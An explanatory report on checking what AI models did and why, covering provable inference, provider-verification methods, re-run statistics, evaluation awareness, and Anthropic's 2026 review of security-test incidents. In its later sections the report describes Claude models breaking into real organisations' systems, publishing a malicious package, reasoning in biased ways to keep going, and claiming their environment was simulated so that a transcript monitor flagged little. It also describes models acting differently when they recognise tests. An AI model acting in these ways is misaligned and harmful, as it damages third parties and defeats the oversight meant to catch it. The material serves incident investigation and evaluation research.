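Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open-weight models, using about a million tokens for each configuration. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and verifier. They measured detection by AUC, which scores how well a test separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a model secretly quantized to 4 bits, the AUC passed 0.999 within 300 tokens. Subtler savings, such as storing the model's working memory at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the honest runs came from a mixture of GPU types and the false-alarm rate was set at 1%, the standard score could not reliably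 detect that one of the models was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. A different way of combining the gaps did detect this reliably.

Those figures concern whether a provider is running the promised system. A dispute over one short answer is harder to settle. Karvonen and colleagues note that with batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, the method verifies the batch as a whole and not each conversation in it. A crude edit to a single answer could still stand out, since replacing "keep" with "double" in the transcript would probably produce a large gap at that token. But a swap between two words with nearly tied scores might escape notice, even though it could matter to the dispute.

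The user or another outsider should contribute to the seed before the model answers, so that the company can't try seeds until it gets a flattering answer.

Most outsiders can't use Token-DiFR on closed models, because they don't have the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See (2026)* describes a way around this, in which the client repeats parts of the computation inside a trusted execution environment and compares the results with the provider's recorded values, within a numerical tolerance. Someone checking an open-weight model doesn't need a shared seed if they request answers at temperature zero, but a dishonest provider could then run the correct model only for those requests.

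#### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

A provider can save a few of the model's internal numbers along with each answer. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer once every 32 tokens and packs each set into 258 bytes. It uses the largest values because rounding disturbs them less than small ones. The verifier runs the model over the same text and compares the values. In the paper's tests, this detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm, across different GPUs. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds fail to detect small deviations such as quantization. Their own fingerprint of the model's internal values, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens.

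*INTELLECT-2 (2025)* describes a practical use of TOPLOC in training a model partly on contributors' computers, which the organisers didn't control. Validators checked the contributors' work up to 100 times faster than the contributors produced it, paid for valid batches and penalised invalid ones. Contributors didn't know which batches the validators would check, so they had a reason to be honest on all of them.

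Internal fingerprints can show that a model processed a text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider can write any text it likes, run the correct model over it and save the resulting numbers. The check will succeed even though the model never chose those words. Karvonen and colleagues call this a proof of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity". In a dispute over a dose recommendation, the fingerprint would show that the model had processed the words "double your dose", but those words could equally have come from the user or the company's staff.

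#### Comparing answers without the weights

*Model Equality Testing (2024)* takes a purely statistical approach. A tester collects answers from a trusted copy of the model and from the suspect API, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The tester doesn't need the weights or the random seeds.

*Real Money, Fake Models (2026)* applied this test to three resellers of access to well-known models, covering eight model configurations. At one reseller, the services sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from the official ones on a mathematics benchmark and a science benchmark. The study used a 5% significance level, at which an honest service would fail about one test in 20. Passing doesn't prove that a service is faithful, according to the paper, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

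Newer methods need less text. *One Token Is Enough (2026)* identifies models from their one-token answers to everyday questions, using at most a few hundred output tokens per audit. The method still needs a trusted source for comparison, such as the original developer's API. Statistical tests can also miss small changes to a model. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 method that could not reliably tell an 8-bit version of a model from the original.

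These comparisons are evidence about the service during the test. If a test shows that the API was serving the wrong model on Tuesday, a transcript from Monday becomes more doubtful, but the test can't prove whether that transcript is authentic.

### Mathematical proofs of a model's computation

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check a computation without having the weights or trusting the company or a chip maker. The company first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without disclosing them. For each answer, it writes the model's calculation as a huge set of equations between whole numbers. The verifier's software tests these equations at random points, and a false calculation has a negligible chance of passing. A proof that also reveals nothing about the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof.

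Such proofs used to be far too slow for large models. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, according to Karvonen and colleagues. At one proof per token, a 2,000-token answer would have taken about 18 days to prove.

In November 2026, Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests uses ranging from consumer products to checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. Committing to the weights is done once per model, takes about 39 minutes, and covers roughly 16 million requests.

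*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proved a 4,096-token request in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Unlike FlashProve, it reveals some information about the model's internal values. Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits open-weight models.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
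| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Cost relative to running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Checks random sampling | No | Yes |

The two cost ratios aren't directly comparable, because FlashProve's baseline is standard serving software on eight GPUs and Sable's is its own serving program.

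The two systems also differ in what they prove, which matters more than these overheads. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, the most likely continuation of a text. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Sable covers the complete reply, where it stops, and the random draws. The seed for those draws depends on a number the client supplies, which prevents the company from choosing a seed that suits it.

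Both systems prove the output of a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary floating-point results depend on the order of the additions. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely token at only 86.3% of positions. A company that wants to prove its answers therefore has to serve the whole-number version to users. If it serves the ordinary model and later runs the whole-number version for the proof, the proof covers a different calculation. Such a proof is not evidence that the earlier floating-point run took place, as *Seal, Then Sample (2026)* notes about its own less compute-intensive method.

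Song's FlashProve-Next tries to close this gap by recording the ordinary computation as it happens and proving randomly chosen pieces of it afterwards. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every answer and still pass. That may be acceptable for catching a provider that saves money by running a cheaper model, but it doesn't help in a dispute over whether one word was "halve" or "double". Stricter settings need more samples and computing but still tolerate some replaced tokens. The system is also at an early stage, and one proof for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

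*Hollow-LLM Attack (2026)* argues that a valid proof doesn't guarantee that a provider did all the work of the large model it declared. The proof software may also have bugs. FlashProve's developers verified the protocol with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments, but Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match.

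### When several agents share the blame

Many failures involve a chain of messages between agents, so proving that one model produced a given output settles only part of the dispute. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines signed records with replay for groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors. Each participant signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it is acting on. The system seals these messages in an append-only record. After an accident, investigators define the bad outcome, trace the messages that led to it, and re-run the events with some of those messages removed.

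If two agents each order a robot arm to move, and either order would have been enough to injure a worker, only removing both orders prevents the injury. Audita then gives each agent a responsibility of 1/2, because the smallest change that prevents the injury involves two messages. In other cases, Audita also counts messages that the replay must hold fixed.

A correct replay can still assign responsibility to an innocent party. Du and Chen describe a malicious agent that issues a harmful order only when it sees a certain innocent message from another agent. Removing that message prevents the harm, so replay gives its sender full causal responsibility. Audita therefore treats a participant as culpable only if it also broke a duty recorded beforehand.

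Audita was tested on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems. Its error in assigning responsibility was about a third of that of the standard method, in which a language model reads the log and judges who was at fault. Audita also recovered the planted responsibility exactly on a benchmark that Du and Chen built from the structures of public robot accidents. Both tests took place under favourable conditions, because the researchers knew the right answers and could control the replay.

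The guarantees rest on three assumptions: investigators can re-run the system exactly, participants influence each other only through recorded messages, and nobody steals a signing key. Exact replay requires fixed weights and seeds. It also requires running one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server, because simultaneous requests can alter the results even in batch-invariant modes, according to Du and Chen. On hosted models, repeated replays give only a statistical estimate. If one agent influences another through something the record doesn't cover, such as moving an object in a shared room, the analysis can miss it.

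Du and Chen write that Audita "audits the *event*, not the model", and all evidence that a model produced an output has the same limit. Even flawless proof that a chatbot told a patient to double a dose would not show whether the advice was right for that patient or how often the model gives it.

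## How many re-runs show that a model would, or would not, do it again?

A single re-run that shows the behaviour establishes that the model can do it again under those conditions. Re-runs without the behaviour can't establish that the model will never repeat it, but they put an upper limit on how often it is likely to.

### What clean runs rule out

Suppose each run has the same probability p of showing the behaviour, regardless of the results of the other runs. The probability that none of n runs shows it is then (1 − p)^n. If the behaviour has a 5% rate, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that it won't appear in any of 20 re-runs.

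A reviewer usually has the opposite problem, because the clean runs are known and p isn't. The usual approach is to find the largest p that would still give n clean runs at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 clean runs, the bound is 13.9%, so the company in the heart-medicine example can't rule out that its chatbot gives the dangerous answer to one in seven or eight people who ask. When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. It takes about 300 clean runs to lower the bound to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

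The same equation gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

| True rate | Chance that 20 runs are all clean | Chance that 300 runs are all clean | Chance that 3,000 runs are all clean | Runs needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 4.9% | almost 0 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 74% | 5.0% | 2,995 |
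| 0.01% | 99.8% | 97% | 74% | 29,956 |

The chance that p lies below a 95% bound depends partly on what the reviewer had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) avoids this difficulty by calculating how far a result should shift the odds between two possible rates. One of its examples is AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts for testing whether a model will produce harmful answers. If the reviewer is undecided between a harm rate of 1% and one of 0.5%, a clean result on all 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies them by only 1.3.

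A single harmful answer in 520 prompts still favours a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1%, because we would expect about five harmful answers at 1% and about three at 0.5%.

When some re-runs show the behaviour, the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method, gives a range for p. One hit in 20 runs gives a 95% range of 0.1% to 25%. The agent that deleted the database in 50 of 100 continuations has a range of about 40% to 60%, which is much narrower relative to the observed rate.

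Showing that a fix has worked takes more runs than finding the problem. Kaur calculates that an evaluator must test each version of a model on about 3,679 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

### Tries that nobody reports

These formulas apply only when every run is reported. If a person tries N times and publishes only the worst answer, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of runs, that chance is 0.1% after one try, 9.5% after 100 and 95% after 3,000. Readers can therefore learn very little about p from a published example unless the publisher also gives the number of tries.

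Better attestation doesn't solve this problem, because the signature on one transcript doesn't reveal how many others the user threw away.

Companies can also be selective about which runs they report. If a model shows a behaviour in 5% of runs, a company that keeps running batches of 20 until the behaviour is absent from a whole batch will need about three batches on average. It could then truthfully announce 20 runs in a row without the behaviour. Fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting them all prevents this.

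Selection can also make a system look more capable than it is. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), which proposes a reporting standard for AI programming tools, describes a hypothetical model that averages 0.328 over 100 runs. Its single reported run scores 0.658, and the best of ten scores 0.931. A reader's opinion of the model could depend on which of these three numbers the developer published.

Testers can also select among prompts. If someone tries 200 wordings and finds one that produces the dangerous answer, the original user's wording may produce it at a quite different rate.

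### Runs that resemble one another

Suppose an evaluator writes 100 medical prompts and samples ten answers to each, for 1,000 answers in total. Some prompts may nearly always lead to bad advice and others almost never. If so, once the evaluator has seen a few answers to a prompt, the rest add little information.

The design effect measures how much information this kind of clustering costs. If there are m answers per prompt, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt is ρ, then:

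design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 182 independent ones (1,000 divided by 5.5). If all 1,000 were clean, the upper bound on the harm rate would be roughly 1.6%, instead of the 0.3% that 1,000 independent runs would give. The 1.6% is a rough guide because the design effect is an approximation, as Kaur points out. For a published bound, Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

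Taking more samples from the same prompts soon stops helping. With 10,000 answers to each of the 100 prompts, the evaluator would have a million answers but only about as much information as 200 independent ones would give. One answer to each of 1,000 different prompts could give as much information as 1,000 independent answers. But if the dispute is about one prompt, the reviewer needs repeated runs of that prompt, and each run counts as an independent answer.

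Different prompts may also resemble one another, because evaluators often write many of them from one template. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, a test set's effective size is about 29% of its apparent size. Messages are even more closely related when a human attacker adapts each one to the model's previous replies. An expert who sends 100 such messages has made one attempt, and repeating it means starting again with a new operator or a fresh random seed.

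Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows how counting prompts instead of responses can obscure a result. According to Kaur, the card reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, which would be more useful because users receive individual responses.

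Some research recommends small numbers of runs per prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, for Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority verdict of 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and three runs matched it 95% of the time. That is good enough for sorting prompts by whether the model usually refuses or usually answers, but a majority verdict would count a prompt as safe even if nine of its 20 answers were harmful. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) suggests that estimates settle after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. Even with 50 runs, there is a 61% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time.

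### Error bars in practice

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to measure and report the statistical noise in AI test scores. For n independent pass-or-fail runs with an observed rate q, the textbook 95% error bar is q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n). When no run shows the behaviour, q is 0 and the error bar has no width, which would wrongly imply that 20 clean runs prove the behaviour never happens. A clean result therefore needs the exact bound or the rule of three.

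The author checklist in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) calls for error bars or something similar, and a statement of which sources of variation they cover. Companies' safety disclosures often give less. In a preliminary review of nine such documents, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of harmful outputs and trials. None of the nine gave the clustering information a reader would need to interpret such a result.

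### Behaviours too rare to sample

A behaviour that occurs once in a million uses will occur about ten times a day in a product with ten million daily uses. Lowering the upper bound on its rate to one in a million would take about three million clean, independent runs, and that result would still be compatible with ten cases a day. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the most a test could feasibly include. On that assumption, if the reviewer fears a rate below about one in 70,000, a clean result can't double the odds that the true rate is half that.

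In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tried to estimate such risks from much smaller tests. A prompt that the model refuses every time in a short test still has some probability of getting a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. A sample of prompts will contain a few with much higher probabilities than the rest, and a larger sample will usually contain some that are higher still. The method measures how fast the highest probabilities rise as the sample grows, then extends the trend to larger samples.

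For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of about 10^−6, and the riskiest in 1,000 has about 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 10^−1.78, or 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores.

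They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model's token probabilities, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of replies. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some missed by far more, so the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

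Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n prompts gets one reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance that at least one prompt produces the behavior can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to do so. With 100,000 prompts that each have a one-in-100,000 probability of producing it, the chance is 63%.

The paper acknowledges that the method depends on only ten data points and that the test prompts may not include the most dangerous kind. It also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as the testers did. Its largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, which is still far fewer than the billions a popular model receives.

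A later test was less favourable. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, taken from the public collection WildChat. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

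Schwarzer and Niekum explain how a forecast can be too low. If one prompt in 100 million belongs to an especially dangerous kind, a test of one million prompts will probably contain none of them, but ten billion uses will include about 100. The trend among ordinary prompts may not reflect a kind that the sample lacks. The forecast can also be too low if the highest scores rise faster than a straight line. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast, which cut the squared error on the toxic prompts to about a third. Fine-tuning might help a developer before release, but a reviewer can't use it to investigate an old incident, because it changes the model.

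Other researchers use importance sampling, which makes the rare behaviour more common and then corrects the estimate to account for that. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes creating an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, sampling from that version, and giving each harmful answer less weight. If the unsafe version writes a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, each appearance of that answer counts as one thousandth of an occurrence.

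Importance sampling can fail without any obvious sign. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. At the rarest end, importance sampling over prompts often found no prompt that triggered the behaviour, so it gave an estimate of exactly zero. Another method tended to give estimates that were too high. The paper's own method breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as six successive one-in-ten steps make a one-in-a-million event. It often had smaller errors, but it was tested only on very small models and needs access to a model's internal values.

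None of these methods has been shown to give reliable rates for one-in-a-million behaviour in a leading model. A developer can still learn from a forecast that a clean test isn't reassuring.

### Could the test have found the behaviour?

Clean runs are evidence only if the test can detect the behaviour. A positive control checks this by applying the same test to a case where the right answer is known to be "yes". In the heart-medicine dispute, the company could start by giving the user's transcript to the person or program that grades the new answers. If the grader doesn't flag the advice to double the dose, the 20 clean results are no evidence that the model wouldn't give that advice.

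Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, describe three clean results that turned out to be meaningless. They were looking for a programming fault that lets a language model use later words when it processes earlier ones. The fault makes the model look better in tests than it will be when it has to write the next word itself. Their audit runs the model on two texts that differ only in the last token and compares its internal values at every earlier position. Any difference means information has leaked backwards.

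Kim and colleagues' audit found no differences anywhere in three versions of the Falcon-H1 model because the models had loaded incorrectly and gave identical outputs whatever the input. As a positive control, the researchers had also planted 24 faults in each version, one at a time, and the audit found none of them. On eight other models, it found all 192 planted faults. The researchers now accept a clean result only if the positive control succeeds on the same loaded copy of the model.

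The tests had a second weakness. Their texts were only 48 tokens long, but some models process text in chunks of 128 or 256 tokens. Longer texts revealed a real fault in two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, that leaked information only from one chunk to another. A 48-token test could find planted faults that didn't depend on length, but it could never have triggered this one. A positive control therefore has to resemble the suspected failure. If a chatbot gives bad advice only after 40 turns, a control that works on the first turn doesn't show whether the test was long enough.

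A positive control can also show how much to adjust the bound. If the grader catches only half of the known bad answers, the upper bound on the true rate after 300 clean runs is about 2% instead of 1%.

When attackers adapt to the model, the evaluator also needs to know how often they succeed against acceptable models. In Kaur's example, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. If the attack instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the same failure raises the odds only 1.5-fold. According to Kaur, laboratories often build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how well their tests did on those models.

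### A re-run is not the original situation

More runs give a more precise estimate of what happens in the test. They don't correct any difference between the test and real use.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured this difference at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and compared the rates with those in real traffic after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, though, assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well overall as the forecasts.

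The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own real traffic. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the test software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

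A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Their AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest scored highest. In the OpenAI study, GPT-5.2 identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to account for much of this.

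A model may recognise a test when asked without acting on it. Williams and colleagues also found that the model's written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in traditional alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

The evidence on whether this awareness changes behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. Other researchers have changed the awareness directly by altering a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that pushing Llama-3.1-8B along an internal direction that separates tests from real use changed its behaviour on three tasks, while random changes of the same size had no such effect. According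 to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, suppressing the model's awareness made it cooperate more with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. The effect probably depends on the model and the behaviour, so a reviewer can't assume that it is zero.

A model may behave better because it expects someone to check its work, or worse because it believes its actions have no real consequences. The second possibility matters for re-runs of the 2026 incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests.

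Some evaluators have decided that their results were too unreliable to use. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often described the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour to show what it would do in a real emergency. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give any assessment of a leading model's alignment for a similar reason.

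A model that mentions tests less often may be noticing fewer of them, or it may be noticing just as many without writing it down. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, made this point about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast.

Suppose a model gives unsafe advice in 5% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. Its measured rate will be 0.05%, which is 100 times too low. Running the test a million times would only make that wrong figure more precise. Starting the re-runs from real conversations reduces the problem. When Williams and colleagues did this, GPT-5.2 showed signs of test awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. They could check this only because they had access to the real traffic, which outside reviewers usually don't.

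## What do records and re-runs each add to an incident investigation?

When Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic had the transcripts, which showed what the models had done, and could still run the models. Re-runs helped to change the company's explanation of why the models had done it, and gave some idea of whether they would do it again.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents that happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration, it did. None of the prompts specified which systems were out of bounds. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

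| Model | Runs | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed, and then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's | In the most closely studied run, the company's system stopped responding |
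| Internal research model | 1 | It broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its assigned target shut down | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It entered an outsider's machine after trying and failing to abort the task | It ran out of tokens |

### What the transcripts established

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) reports that on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, it had found three incidents. The first two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions, which might never have been discovered without the stored transcripts.

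The search had missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained the fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. It picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

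The claim that there were no other incidents depends on how well the search works. Finding all four known incidents was a weak positive control, because a search that finds only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like before it ran the larger search, and an unknown incident might look different.

In another test, Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through one of its monitors, a Claude model that reads agents' transcripts and flags dangerous conduct. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that everything around it was simulated and the monitor accepted that claim. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The larger search also relied on Claude to read transcripts, so it could have made the same mistake elsewhere, although it did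 pick out the Mythos 5 run.

Transcripts also leave out much of what happens on other people's machines. An agent's transcript contains the commands it sent and the replies it received, but establishing when a repository took down a package, or whether an attempted login worked, may require the other organisation's logs. The day after publishing its September report, Anthropic corrected two details. The software repository had removed the malicious package in less than an hour, not after about 90 minutes, and the research model had got into one neighbouring system, not several.

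### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. By Anthropic's account, the models attacked real systems because they believed the prompt's statement that there was no internet access and took the systems for part of the exercise. The company was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three models then involved, had stopped by itself.

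By the end of August, Anthropic had blamed two alignment problems as well as poor operational security, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The September report withdrew the July interpretation. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had said. It now described biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

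Better record-keeping would not have prevented the July error. The transcript is good evidence that Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation, but whether it believed this is a separate claim. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it had reached was simulated. The text is consistent with either an honest mistake or a convenient excuse.

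Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence in front of it by showing separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1% of cases.

Part of that gap is reasonable. The original model's prompt said there was no internet access, and a careful person who read it would also start out expecting a simulation. The copies hadn't seen that prompt. They were also asked about the matter directly, while the original model was free to ignore it and often did.

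The way Mythos 5's answers changed during the run is stronger evidence of bias. Anthropic cut the transcript at many points, inserted a question about whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and sampled the answers. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of answers. This share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400. The prompt stayed the same throughout, and signs that the network was real had been accumulating.

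The answers also depended on the apparent audience. When the question came as a private note that the operators would not see, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise. An investigator who asks a model only once why it did something and quotes the reply might have gotten a different one by wording the question differently.

Anthropic also used experimental tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. At 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated. At 44 of these, one tool's output suggested the model was representing the environment as real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive.

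### Editing the transcript and running the model again

A transcript contains one sequence of events, so it can't show which part of the situation caused an action. Anthropic tested possible causes by resampling from edited transcripts:

1. The researchers cut the transcript shortly before a harmful action.
2. They changed the evidence in front of the model, for example by adding a sign that a website was real.
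3. They let the model continue many times. When a continuation lasted more than one turn, another Claude model made up the tool results.
4. A grading model decided whether each continuation contained the action in question.
5. They compared the results with continuations from the unedited transcript.

For Mythos 5, they did this just before the model committed to its plan to publish the package. Adding evidence of a real network raised the share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. At an earlier point, before the model had done any harm, it acted outside the test environment in between 74% and 89% of continuations, whichever evidence it saw.

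This result is strong evidence against the July explanation. If the attack had depended entirely on a sincere belief in the simulation, serious doubts about the simulation should have made the attack less common.

The belief still seems to have mattered somewhat. Strong hints that the target was real had not stopped the original attack, but when the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued it. In 22% of continuations, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

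The position of a warning also mattered. The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the named systems was the last thing in the context, 55% of the time when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% of the time when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model continues largely because it has already been acting that way.

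The same method pointed to a different cause for Opus 4.7. This model had recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. Continuations from the unedited transcript acted against the company 69% of the time. Adding a record of a long-established business barely changed the rate, which fell to 67%. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut it to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were read-only. A direct message from the operator cut it to zero. A single explanation or fix for all the incidents would have missed this difference.

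These percentages only roughly measure how often a model attacks. In the experiment with added evidence, Mythos 5 took the relevant actions about 45% of the time at its decision to publish. In another experiment, which sampled only one turn from the same point, it went ahead about 77% of the time. The experiments differed in length and in what was counted.

Anthropic's staff could not check every grade by hand. The company trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient is likely to affect both sides of a comparison. It also warns that invented tool results may make the model behave unusually, and that a continuation may go wrong partly because the transcript already contains hours of bad behaviour.

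### Was the research model's decision to stop typical?

In its July report, Anthropic noted that only the newest model had recognised a real target and stopped unprompted, which was the behaviour the company most wanted to see. Anthropic cautioned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents, but thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

Re-runs cast doubt on that hope. Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where it had backed off and let it continue for up to ten actions at a time. It backed off again in only 5.5% of continuations. The transcript accurately recorded the model stopping, but that outcome was uncommon.

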